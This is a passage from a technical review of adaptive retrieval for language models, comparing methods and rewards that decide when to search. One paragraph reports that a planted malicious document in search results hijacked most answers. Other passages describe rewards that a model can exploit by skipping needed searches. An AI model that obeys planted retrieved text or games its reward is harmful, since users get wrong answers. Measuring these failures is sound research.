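A rule that only determines whether to search also doesn't determine how many searches a chain needs. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) trains a small language model to choose one of three strategies for each question. Label A means answering from memory, B means searching once, and C means searching repeatedly with IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning sentence. A question about which country has Paris as its capital should get an A. One about when the people who captured Malakoff reached the region around Philipsburg should get a C because it takes four steps.

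No existing dataset had such labels, so Jeong and colleagues produced them automatically. They tried all three strategies on each training question and used the label of the simplest one that gave the right answer. If memory and a single search both succeeded, for example, the label was A. If all three failed, they labeled the question B if it came from a single-hop dataset and C if it came from a multi-hop one.

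The labels for failed questions conflict with the decision rule. If every strategy gives a wrong answer, searching gains nothing, but label C assigns the question to the strategy that uses the most computation. This could affect many questions. In the MuSiQue test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, memory or a single search succeeded on 16.4% of questions and IRCoT on 13.8%. Even if IRCoT's successes were all on different questions, all three strategies would have failed on about 70%. Jeong and colleagues used other models and training questions, so their share may differ.

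A classifier trained this way might also learn to recognize a dataset's style instead of a question's difficulty. If the model answers a question correctly by luck, the question still gets label A, which wrongly trains the classifier to treat it as answerable from memory. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain errors.

Even so, when Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the classifier, it made fewer searches than IRCoT with little loss of accuracy. On 2WikiMultihopQA, both scored 45.4%, but the classifier averaged 2.6 searches and IRCoT averaged 4.4. On MuSiQue, the classifier scored 14.0% with 3.6 searches, while IRCoT scored 13.8% with 4.1. On HotpotQA, the classifier scored 2.4 points lower than IRCoT but made about two-thirds as many searches.

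### Agreement between two closed-book answers

A system can also test the model's memory on the question itself. In *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the model answers twice without searching, first directly and then using a passage about the question that it writes from memory. If the two answers agree, PAIRS returns that answer. If they differ, it searches once with the question and once with the model's passage, then keeps the three documents that best match both.

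With Qwen2.5 7B, PAIRS skipped retrieval for an average of 24.5% of questions across six test sets. The table shows exact-match scores for the two multi-hop sets and for all six. The last row gives the scores when PAIRS's search method is used on every question, so the difference between the last two rows is how much skipping retrieval lowers the score.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average of six sets |
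|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary retrieval** | 34.8% | 29.2% | 33.7% |
| **PAIRS** | 35.1% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| **PAIRS's search, never skipped** | 36.6% | 28.5% | 35.6% |

Skipping retrieval lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on each multi-hop set. All of the loss came from the skipped questions, which were 26% of HotpotQA and 31% of 2WikiMultihopQA. Retrieval would have raised accuracy on those questions by about 5 or 6 points, so skipping was worthwhile only if avoiding a search is worth more than about 0.05 of a correct answer. PAIRS also requires extra generation, because the model has to write a passage and two answers before the system can decide whether to search.

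When the two answers agreed, they were right only 50.5% of the time on average. The true figure is probably higher, because exact match can mark correct answers wrong. Still, agreement is weak evidence of knowledge when both answers come from the same weights. A model that wrongly names Jeff Beck as the original singer of "Superstition" may write a passage about Beck and then use it to support the same wrong answer.

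These shared errors can make agreement between the two answers much less reliable. Suppose the direct answer is right 30% of the time, and the second answer repeats it in 80% of those cases. If the second answer also repeats 5% of the wrong direct answers, 87% of agreed answers are right. If it repeats 30% of them, 53% are right, which is close to what PAIRS achieved.

Accidental agreement is more likely on comparison questions. A question such as "Which of these two directors is older?" has only two plausible answers, so two independent guesses would agree half the time. This may be one reason PAIRS did worse than ordinary retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA, which contains many comparison questions.

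Chen and colleagues concluded that hallucinations did little harm on questions where retrieval was skipped. When they ran a search for every agreed answer that contained a number, the average score rose only from 35.03% to 35.12%. This test leaves out false names, which are a common cause of failure in a chain.

### Scores based on the model's uncertainty

A cheaper test uses the probabilities that the model calculates anyway. When a model is about to write a name, it may give one token nearly all the probability or spread it across several. Entropy measures this spread:

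H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If one token has 90% and another has 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If each has 50%, it is 0.69. A system can average the entropy over all the tokens in an answer or use the highest value. Another kind of score measures how many words several answers to the same question share.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 such scores with eight more elaborate systems, including IRCoT and Adaptive-RAG. For each score, they trained a small classifier to predict whether the closed-book answer was right. The system kept the answer if the classifier predicted it was right and otherwise searched once with BM25.

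On single-hop questions, the best simple score for each dataset beat every elaborate system on Natural Questions (51.2% against 49.6%) and SQuAD (31.8% against 29.8%). On TriviaQA, it was only 0.4 points behind the best elaborate system.

The researchers conclude that the simple scores also match the elaborate systems on multi-hop questions, but their figures are less favorable than that.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
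|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory only** | 28.6% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| **One search for every question** | 41.0% | 37.4% | 10.0% |
| **Best uncertainty score** | 41.4% | 38.4% | 10.4% |
| **Best elaborate system** | 43.8% | 45.6% | 14.0% |
| **Ideal uncertainty score** | 46.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |

On each set, the system using the best score trailed the best elaborate system by 2.4 to 7.2 points. With 500 questions per set, chance could explain the smaller differences but probably not the 7.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. The systems using these scores searched for 98% or 99% of the questions, so they worked almost the same way as a system that always searches once.

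Most of the elaborate systems could search several times, an advantage that has little to do with deciding when to search. DRAGIN, which searches when important words have low probabilities, had the highest score on 2WikiMultihopQA, but its signal was slightly worse than chance at identifying wrong closed-book answers. Its success there must have come from making nearly three searches per question and writing better queries.

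The simple scores took much less computation, with at most one search and about two model runs per question, compared with 5.8 runs for DRAGIN on 2WikiMultihopQA. Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models, took up to 62 runs and about eight searches and scored slightly lower than DRAGIN. The count of two runs seems to leave out the extra answers that some of the simple scores require, though entropy requires none.

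#### The distance to an ideal score

The ideal score in the table triggers a search exactly when the closed-book answer is wrong. It would beat the best real score by 4.6 points on HotpotQA, 11.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 6.0 on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the best real score achieved only about 8% of the ideal score's improvement over always searching. On MuSiQue, the best real score did slightly worse than never searching.

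Weak signals explain part of this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how often an uncertainty score is higher for a wrong closed-book answer than for a right one, where 50% is chance. Their five leading scores reached 59% to 70% on the multi-hop sets. Also, only 5% of HotpotQA questions are ones a model gets right from memory but would get wrong with a search, so a rough signal can hardly pick them out without also skipping useful searches.

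Even the ideal score reflects only a. A chooser using it would search on 89% of MuSiQue questions, but only 5.8% of all the questions would change from wrong to right. A chooser that also knew b could get the same accuracy by searching on only that 5.8%. It would search on 17% of questions instead of 71% on HotpotQA, and 18% instead of 68% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the possible reduction in searches on these sets therefore depends on predicting when a search will fail.

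Signals from the question alone have done no better on MuSiQue. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), a system that used the popularity of the named entities to decide when to search retrieved text for 89% of the questions and scored 10.6%, the same as Llama scored from memory. Systems that used the type of question or its predicted complexity scored 10.4% and 10.6%, respectively.

A company using one of these scores would also have to apply it to questions unlike those used to train the classifier. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained on one test set and tested on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but predictions of what the model knew often became much worse, and the systems tended to search more. Accuracy can fall so little simply because an extra search usually does little harm. All of these results come from one small model from 2024. A stronger model would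 answer more questions from memory, so it might be able to skip more searches.

### Searching when the next sentence looks uncertain

The decisions so far concern the whole question, but a model may need help with only one hop. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) presents FLARE, an early method that decides separately for each sentence whether to retrieve. The model first drafts the next sentence without new passages. If every token in the draft has a probability above a chosen threshold, FLARE keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it searches, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in the prompt.

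FLARE bases the query on the draft, so a wrong draft can misdirect the search, as a wrong sentence can with IRCoT. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. To avoid searching for Pennsylvania, FLARE can delete the low-probability words from the query or turn them into a question about which university Biden attended.

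With a GPT-3.5 model on 2WikiMultihopQA, FLARE raised exact match to 51.0%, compared with 39.4% for a single search and 28.2% for no search. In later tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that FLARE beat a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA (42.4% against 37.4%) but scored lower on HotpotQA (37.2% against 41.0%) and MuSiQue (9.0% against 10.0%), despite making about three or four searches per question.

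A token can have a low probability because of wording rather than a missing fact. A model may be able to name Wonder's mother but split its probability between "was" and "is". If each token in a 20-token sentence has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold because of wording alone, about a third of such sentences will trigger an unnecessary search. The method also misses false names that the model writes with high probability, and it needs access to token probabilities.

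### Searching between the steps of long reasoning

Newer reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so deciding at every sentence whether to retrieve would be slow. REALM-Retrieve, the system in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), instead decides once after each reasoning step, defined as a complete inference that may take several sentences. A small classifier finds where each step ends, and the steps average 127 tokens.

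After each step, the system combines three measures into an uncertainty score:

score = 0.40 × stated uncertainty + 0.35 × entity uncertainty + 0.25 × disagreement

For stated uncertainty, the system asks the model to rate its confidence in the current conclusion from 0 to 100. As the paper describes it, the system divides this rating by 100 and adds it to the uncertainty score, which would give a confident model a higher score. The paper's worked example treats low values as low uncertainty, so the researchers presumably subtract the result from one first. For entity uncertainty, the system looks up each name in the step and measures how thin or ambiguous the collection's coverage of it is. For disagreement, the system has the model continue an important step in three different ways and compares the results.

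A second small network reads this score along with the question, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches, then decides whether to search. Guo and colleagues trained it with a reward that closely resembles the decision rule:

reward = F1 − λ₁ × number of searches − λ₂ × delay

The weight λ₁ corresponds to c. It fell from 0.5 to 0.1 during training, so by the end a search had to add more than 0.1 to F1 to be worthwhile, before counting the delay. When the network triggers a search, another component generates the query, and the model continues reasoning with the most relevant sentences from the results.

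The table gives F1 scores, with the average number of searches in brackets, for a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No search** | 51.2 (0) | 47.3 (0) | 48.7 (0) |
| **One search before reasoning** | 62.8 (1) | 60.1 (1) | 59.4 (1) |
| **IRCoT** | 67.9 (4.1) | 66.2 (3.8) | 65.4 (3.4) |
| **REALM-Retrieve** | 71.8 (1.9) | 69.7 (1.7) | 71.2 (1.8) |

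Search-R1, which trains the reasoning model to decide when to search, scored 66.8 on MuSiQue with 2.4 searches. REALM-Retrieve's lead over IRCoT on MuSiQue grew with the number of hops, from 3.2 points for two hops to 5.8 for three and 8.4 for four.

Penalizing searches changes how these methods compare. If each search subtracts 0.1 points and delay carries no penalty, REALM-Retrieve scores 0.53 points per MuSiQue question. Searching once scores 0.49, about the same as not searching, and IRCoT scores 0.31. A company that values accuracy more relative to searches would rank IRCoT above searching once or not at all.

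The best evidence that timing matters is a test that changed only when the system searched, replacing the uncertainty score with random choices but keeping the average at 1.8 searches. F1 on MuSiQue fell from 71.2 to 62.7. Removing stated uncertainty alone lowered F1 to 68.4, removing entity uncertainty lowered it to 69.1, and removing disagreement lowered it to 70.3. A system trained on HotpotQA still scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, so the timing signal isn't specific to one set of questions.

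The comparison with IRCoT is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues describe their version of IRCoT as searching after every sentence, and they give an average of 23 tokens per sentence. Its reasoning averaged 11,284 tokens, or about 490 sentences, but it made only 3.4 searches per question. Either it searched on some other schedule or the token counts include text that the search program didn't process. REALM-Retrieve's count of 1.8 searches also seems to leave out the lookups used to compute the entity measure and the searches it runs early in case the model needs them.

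One example is the question of who directed the film that won Best Picture in the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalls 1989 with little uncertainty and names *Driving Miss Daisy*. The system then searches once to check the film and again to find its director. But the question is ambiguous, because *Driving Miss Daisy* won the award for 1989 films at the 1990 ceremony, while *Rain Man* won at the 1989 ceremony. A search triggered by doubt about a fact may not reveal that the question has two readings.

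REALM-Retrieve did worse than a single search on 12% of questions, most of them simple two-hop questions for which the passages retrieved early were enough. Guo and colleagues suggest judging a question's complexity first, much as Adaptive-RAG does, and using step-by-step retrieval decisions only for harder questions.

They also examined 847 questions the system got wrong. In 31% of them, the system searched while the model was still exploring different approaches, and the results led the model to settle on one too early. In another 26%, the query was poor, for example because "Washington" could mean a person or a state.

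In the remaining 43%, the collection didn't contain the needed information, so changing the timing could not have helped. The entity measure may make these searches more likely, because its value rises when the collection has little text about a name, which is also when a search is least likely to succeed. Guo and colleagues propose that future systems skip the search when the collection lacks relevant evidence, which would mean estimating b as well as a.

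## Training a model to decide when to search

REALM-Retrieve uses a separate network to decide when to search. Developers can instead train the language model itself to decide by letting it practice with a search tool and rewarding good results, though what it learns depends on what they reward.

### Rewarding only correct answers

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning. The model reasons in writing and can write a search query at any point. After each query, a program adds three Wikipedia passages, and the model continues until it gives an answer. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the official one and 0 otherwise.

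The 7-billion-parameter model trained to search scored 43.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 29.9% for an untrained model given one search and 24.2% for a model trained the same way without a search tool. On MuSiQue, the scores were 19.6%, 5.8% and 8.3%, in the same order.

But this reward does not discourage needless searches. In GRPO, one of the two training methods that Jin and colleagues tried, the model attempts each question several times, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt at the "Superstition" question is right, they all earn 1, including any that searched four times for facts the model could supply from memory. No attempt is above average, so training changes nothing. If searching raises the success rate even slightly, say from 60% to 62%, the attempts that searched score higher on average and training favors them. A reward for correctness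 alone therefore sets c to zero in the earlier rule, b − a > c.

Under the prompt, the model could search if it lacked knowledge, but it searched more and more often as training went on. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested the released 7-billion-parameter model on seven question sets, four of them multi-hop. It searched on every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them correctly from memory. Its average accuracy with search was 39.4%.

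Some of the searches on that 27.6% were useful, because a right answer can be based on a factual error. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answers from memory that Javier Alva Orlandini was a politician, but wrongly treats him as Mexican instead of Peruvian. The measure counts a search for him as needless because the one-word answer was right.

The measure also counts a search as needed whenever memory fails, even if the search fails too. Both fail on at least 33% of all questions, since the model got 72.4% wrong from memory and only 39.4% right with search.

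Lin and colleagues summarize a model's choices in a decision score, which applies the F1 formula to skipped searches. Precision is the share of skipped searches where memory was enough, and recall is the share of needless searches that the model skipped. Search-R1 never skips a search, so it scores zero. A model that never searches and gets 27.6% of questions right has a precision of 27.6% and a recall of 100%, so it scores about 43% without ever judging whether a search is needed.

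### Penalizing each search

The obvious remedy is to pay less for an answer that took more searches. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, did this with a method called OTC. One version multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of searches, m:

reward = correctness × cos(πm/(2m + c))

In this formula, c is a constant that controls how fast the factor falls, not the penalty for a search. With c at 4, a correct answer earns 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer always earns zero. A model that is right 60% of the time from memory would therefore earn more on average by searching once only if the search raised its accuracy above about 69%.

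Wang and colleagues found that if they added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, the model could get a higher reward by searching less, even when its answer was wrong. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time from memory and 50% of the time after two searches. Adding the parts gives it an average reward of 1.30 for answering from memory and 1.21 for searching, while multiplying them gives it 0.30 and 0.35.

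The penalty greatly reduced searching in the larger model. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without the penalty, both using the PPO training method.

| Test set | Accuracy, no penalty | Searches | Accuracy, with penalty | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | 38.0% | 3.7 | 38.3% | 1.5 |
| **2WikiMultihopQA** | 32.6% | 4.1 | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| **MuSiQue** | 13.5% | 4.3 | 15.2% | 1.9 |

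Some of the reduction may come from the prompt, which Wang and colleagues changed to tell the model to search only when necessary. The comparison is also easy, because a version of Search-R1 trained with GRPO already made only 2.1 to 2.6 searches on these sets.

With the penalty, the smaller model averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on all seven test sets, whether the questions had one hop or several. An average can hide variation, but figures this uniform suggest that the model learned to search once for almost every question instead of deciding when to search. Its accuracy fell slightly on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

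IKEA, another method from 2025, adds a small reward when the model searches but still answers incorrectly. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), IKEA also trains on a balanced mix of questions the model can and cannot answer from memory. With Lin and colleagues' settings, a correct answer earns 1.2 with no search and 1.13 with one. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the model searched and zero if it didn't.

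That bonus can reward useless searches. Suppose searching does not change the probability p of a right answer. The average reward is then 1.2p for answering from memory and 1.13p + 0.05(1 − p) for answering after one search. Searching gives a higher average reward whenever p is below about 43%, so the model is encouraged to search on hard questions even if the collection contains nothing about them.

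### How a model can earn the reward by skipping searches it needs

Lin and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each search before a correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained this way skipped 77% of the needless searches, but it also skipped many that it needed. When it answered without searching, it was right only 36% of the time. For instance, it named Alexander McQueen as the designer famous for red-soled shoes, when the answer was Christian Louboutin.

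A search penalty of 0.05 can affect training on an easy question as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does on another question, because GRPO normally divides each attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1.00 without searching and 0.95 after one search, and a wrong answer earns 0. If all ten attempts at an easy question are right and half of them searched once, the standard deviation is 0.025 and the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. Five right and five wrong attempts, none of which searched, would get the same scores.

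On a very hard question, every attempt may fail and earn zero, so training on that question neither encourages nor discourages searching. A model that can't reliably tell easy questions from hard ones could then learn from the easy ones to search less in general. This would also explain why making the penalty five times as large only reduced the average from 0.77 searches per question to 0.67.

The larger penalty lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1% but raised the decision score from 47.3% to 48.7%. The score treats a skipped search as the positive class, so a model can score higher by searching too little.

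*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can make a model less likely to try tools before it has learned when they help. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), a reward for efficiency can give every attempt in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal.

### How AdaSearch trains the decision separately

AdaSearch has no penalty for searching. It trains the model to answer questions first and to choose a source afterward:

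1. The model attempts each training question ten times from memory and five times with a search tool. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO compares the closed-book attempts only with each other, and the attempts with search only with each other. Searching therefore can't drive out answering from memory, as it did in Search-R1.
2. The trained model answers each question from memory several more times. If at least half of the answers are right, the program labels the question "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise the label is "no".
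3. The model practices the decision itself. It reads a question, reasons in writing about whether it knows enough, and ends with "yes" or "no". It earns 1 for matching the label and 0 for missing it.

When a user asks a question, the model first decides whether to search. The program then gives it one of two new prompts, to answer either from memory or with the search tool. The reasoning behind the decision doesn't carry over to the new prompt.

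For the "Superstition" question, a model that named Lula Mae Hardaway in six of ten attempts would get the label "yes", while one that always named the singer but rarely named his mother would get "no". Because the single label covers the whole chain, it doesn't teach the model to recall Wonder from memory and search only for his mother's name, although the model can still do this once it has the search tool.

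The labels also don't reflect whether a search would succeed, because they use only the closed-book answers. The first step produces answers with and without search for every question, which would give a rough estimate of both a and b. *SAAS* (2026), by contrast, has the current model attempt each question with and without search, then compares the results to judge whether a search is needed and how many searches are enough.

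*SAAS* repeats this comparison throughout training, because a model that improves may no longer need to search for a fact it once had to look up. AdaSearch avoids much of this problem by creating its labels after the first step. When Lin and colleagues instead rewarded a model for matching labels made before any training, its decision score was 51.3%, compared with 54.0% for AdaSearch. They suspect that the old labels had become wrong for some questions.

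### Results on multi-hop questions

The table shows accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the decision score in brackets. Bamboogle is another multi-hop dataset. Lin and colleagues give the number of searches only for all seven datasets combined. The decision scores for the model that never searches follow from its accuracy and a recall of 100%.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Searches per question, all sets |
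|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never searches** | 20.5% (34) | 28.0% (44) | 5.9% (11) | 23.2% (38) | 0 |
| **Search-R1** | 36.9% (0) | 37.3% (0) | 16.1% (0) | 29.6% (0) | 1.64 |
| **Simple penalty** | 29.8% (49) | 33.1% (58) | 9.9% (16) | 24.8% (44) | 0.77 |
| **IKEA** | 32.0% (58) | 35.0% (60) | 11.5% (14) | 23.2% (46) | 0.88 |
| **AdaSearch** | 33.4% (58) | 38.5% (66) | 14.4% (25) | 28.0% (50) | 1.08 |

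AdaSearch was more accurate than models trained with either penalty on all four datasets. It beat Search-R1 only on 2WikiMultihopQA, but it made 34% fewer searches overall and answered about 20% faster, even with the extra step of deciding whether to search. With a Llama model of similar size, AdaSearch again beat Search-R1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, did slightly worse on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and tied on Bamboogle.

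Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy one would give up to avoid a search. Across all seven sets, average accuracy was 38.1% for Search-R1, 36.0% for AdaSearch and 35.3% for IKEA. With a penalty of 0.05 of a right answer for each search, IKEA scores 0.309 points per question, AdaSearch 0.306 and Search-R1 0.299. If the penalty is below about 0.04, Search-R1 scores highest. Almost no choice of penalty makes AdaSearch the clear winner on this model, although the differences are small and could be noise. AdaSearch has a clearer advantage in accuracy on the multi-hop sets, where the number of searches is unknown.

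AdaSearch's decisions were still poor. When it chose to rely on memory, it was right only 45% of the time by exact match, compared with 50.5% for PAIRS, which needed no training. Requiring nine right answers out of ten for a "yes" label, instead of half, raised AdaSearch's accuracy on these questions to 56%, but the model then skipped only 41% of needless searches, down from 69%.

A model can reason about its own knowledge and still rely on a false memory. When asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, AdaSearch recalled "Mrs. Wilkie Collins" instead of Mary Elizabeth Braddon, judged its own knowledge sufficient and didn't search.

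A correct decision to search can also end in a wrong answer. For a question about when the director of *Panic 5 Bravo* was born, AdaSearch classified its own knowledge as insufficient, but the search returned passages about a different film, *Panic* (2000). The model took that film's director, Henry Bromell, as the bridge entity, searched for his birth year and answered 1947 instead of 1978. Better training on when to search would not have helped, because the error came from using the wrong bridge entity.

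Skipping searches reduces a model's exposure to planted text. Lin and colleagues put a malicious document at the top of the first search results for a set of test questions. The attack succeeded on 91.7% of the questions against Search-R1 and 76.7% against AdaSearch. AdaSearch did better because it searched less often, on 80% of the questions compared with 97% for Search-R1. When either model searched, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time, so AdaSearch was no better at resisting a planted document once it had read one.

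*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes FrugalRAG, which teaches a model when to stop searching, and R1-Searcher++, which turns retrieved facts into training text so that the model needs fewer searches later. Learning when to stop may suit multi-hop questions better than deciding once at the start whether to search, because these questions can differ in how many searches they need.

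### Searching for answers that don't exist

Lin and colleagues gave their models questions that nobody can answer and counted a decision to search as correct. AdaSearch searched every time. By the cost rule, those searches gain nothing if the model would have abstained anyway, and they may do harm if the results lead it to answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured that harm in a study for Apple, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something important, such as whether a question about Georgia's capital is about the country or the US state. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject.

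Nine models answered questions with and without a search tool. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. The paper reports these differences of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for most of the loss, with its correct abstentions falling from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost only 2.5 points on average, and Kimi K2 gained half a point. Those eight gained about 12.6 points on the answerable questions, so search helped most of the models much more than it hurt them on this set.

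If a correct abstention counts as much as a right answer, the averages for all nine models imply that search lowers the total score only when more than about two-thirds of users' questions are unanswerable. The threshold is lower if a false answer is much worse than an abstention.

Search also doubled the average weighted token count per correct response, from about 380 to 765. Xie and colleagues counted each token the model wrote as one, each token it read as a quarter and each search as 500. They then divided the total by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions.

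OpenAI's o4-mini became much more accurate on answerable questions with the first search. Its accuracy peaked at around seven searches, while its correct abstentions kept falling as the search limit rose to 19. Giving it more time to reason nearly tripled the cost per correct response but changed accuracy and abstention by about a point or less, which could easily be chance with some 600 questions of each kind.

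#### Poor results and evidence of no answer

Poor search results mainly made models search more. Xie and colleagues compared a current copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia. Across six models, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high with the noisy pages. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and correct abstentions from 50.2% to 50.1%. Live web search led to slightly higher accuracy (72.3%) but fewer correct abstentions (46.5%), perhaps because the web contains more pages that seem to support an answer.

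The content of the passages made a larger difference. A language model sorted the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. Models correctly abstained on only 16% to 20% of questions when all the passages seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of them suggested there was none. However, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved passages suggested there was no answer, since people rarely write pages saying that something is unknown.

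This comparison doesn't prove that the passages caused the abstentions. When all the results for a question say that nobody knows the answer, the model may be able to recognize even without searching that the question is unanswerable. To test the effect more directly, the researchers wrote ten documents per question, each suggesting that the question had no answer, and added them to the collection. Correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the retriever seldom ranked these documents highly.

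#### Remedies that need no training

Changing the prompt helped more. The table shows averages for six models with search. In the third row, the prompt includes examples of good abstentions. In the fourth, the model first judges whether the question has an answer.

| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
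| **Told that it may abstain** | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| **Shown examples** | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| **Judges the question first** | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| **Documents added** | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Each of the three prompts raised correct abstentions by 10 to 13 points and lowered scores on answerable questions by less than two points. Without search, the same six models had correctly abstained on about 52% of the unanswerable questions, so a prompt more than made up for the drop caused by search. The same prompts might also have helped without search. Testing this would show how much of the problem comes from searching and how much from the general tendency to guess. The results also depend on the judge, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with people 84% of the time.

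Earlier questions can also affect the decision. GPT-4o mini abstained less reliably after several answerable questions, but about as reliably or slightly more so after several unanswerable ones. Testing each question on its own would miss this effect.

#### Commercial assistants

These experiments give only indirect evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google teach their assistants when to search. The training studies used small open models. Xie and colleagues gave most of their models, including two from OpenAI, the same search tool and a limit of ten searches, so an assistant with its own tool and instructions might behave differently.

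They also tested o4-mini-deep-research, an OpenAI system that searches by default. It was more accurate on answerable questions than GPT-4o mini or ordinary o4-mini, but abstained correctly less often. It used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o mini without search. The FACTS tests are a poor measure of needless searching, because their designers chose questions that were hard to answer without a search.

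## Choosing between two finished answers

A system that decides whether to search has to predict how well each source will do. If it produces both answers first, it can compare them, though it then has to search every time and answer twice.

TrustMargin, a method that Xu and colleagues published in June 2026, chooses between the two answers without training. It uses the model that wrote the answers to measure how probable each answer is under three prompts.

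### How TrustMargin scores the answers

The model first gives a closed-book answer, D, from the question alone, then a retrieval-based answer, R, from the question and the 20 passages that BM25 ranks highest. The program then feeds each answer back to the model and reads the probability the model assigns to each token. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of these probabilities. A score of 0 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 100%, and −0.7 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 50%.

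Each answer y gets three scores:

- s_q(y), when the prompt contains only the question
- s_qp(y), when it contains the question and the passages
- s_p(y), when it contains only the passages

TrustMargin combines the six scores into two margins:

M_prior = s_q(R) − s_q(D)

M_bind = [s_qp(R) − s_p(R)] − [s_qp(D) − s_p(D)]

M = M_prior + 0.5 × M_bind

The system returns R if M is greater than −1.5, and D otherwise.

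M_prior measures how plausible the retrieval-based answer (R) is compared with the closed-book answer (D) when the model can't see the passages. M_bind measures how much more the question raises the probability of R than of D when the model can see them. M_bind subtracts each answer's passages-only score because a name that appears throughout the passages can be probable whatever the question is.

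Here are invented scores for two attempts at the "Superstition" question. In the first, the model names the wrong woman from memory but names Lula Mae Hardaway when it uses the passages. In the second, it names Hardaway from memory, but after reading passages about Stevie Wonder's marriage, it names Syreeta Wright, his former wife.

| Prompt | First attempt, D | First attempt, R | Second attempt, D | Second attempt, R |
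|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question only** | −0.5 | −1.7 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| **Question and passages** | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| **Passages only** | −2.2 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −0.6 |

In the first attempt, M_prior is −1.2 and M_bind is 1.0, so M is −0.7 and the system correctly chooses the retrieval-based answer. In the second, M_prior is −1.8 and M_bind is −0.5, so M is −2.05 and the system keeps the closed-book answer. Wright's name is probable in the second attempt mainly because the passages mention her, and adding the question barely raises its probability.

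A threshold of zero would have rejected Hardaway in the first attempt. The model chose D because the question-only prompt favored it, so D nearly always scores higher than R under that prompt, and M_prior is usually negative. The threshold has to be negative to offset this advantage. When M_bind is zero, a threshold of −1.5 lets the system choose R if R's typical token probability under the question-only prompt is more than 22% of D's.

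### Results on two multi-hop sets

Xu and colleagues tested three Llama models on 2WikiMultihopQA and ComplexWebQuestions. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model and test set | Memory | Retrieval | TrustMargin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1B, 2WikiMultihopQA** | 22.17 | 26.40 | 27.29 |
| **1B, ComplexWebQuestions** | 27.46 | 26.01 | 30.60 |
| **3B, 2WikiMultihopQA** | 24.27 | 25.33 | 30.29 |
| **3B, ComplexWebQuestions** | 38.83 | 30.14 | 40.73 |
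| **8B, 2WikiMultihopQA** | 30.98 | 34.30 | 39.48 |
| **8B, ComplexWebQuestions** | 43.51 | 38.25 | 45.74 |

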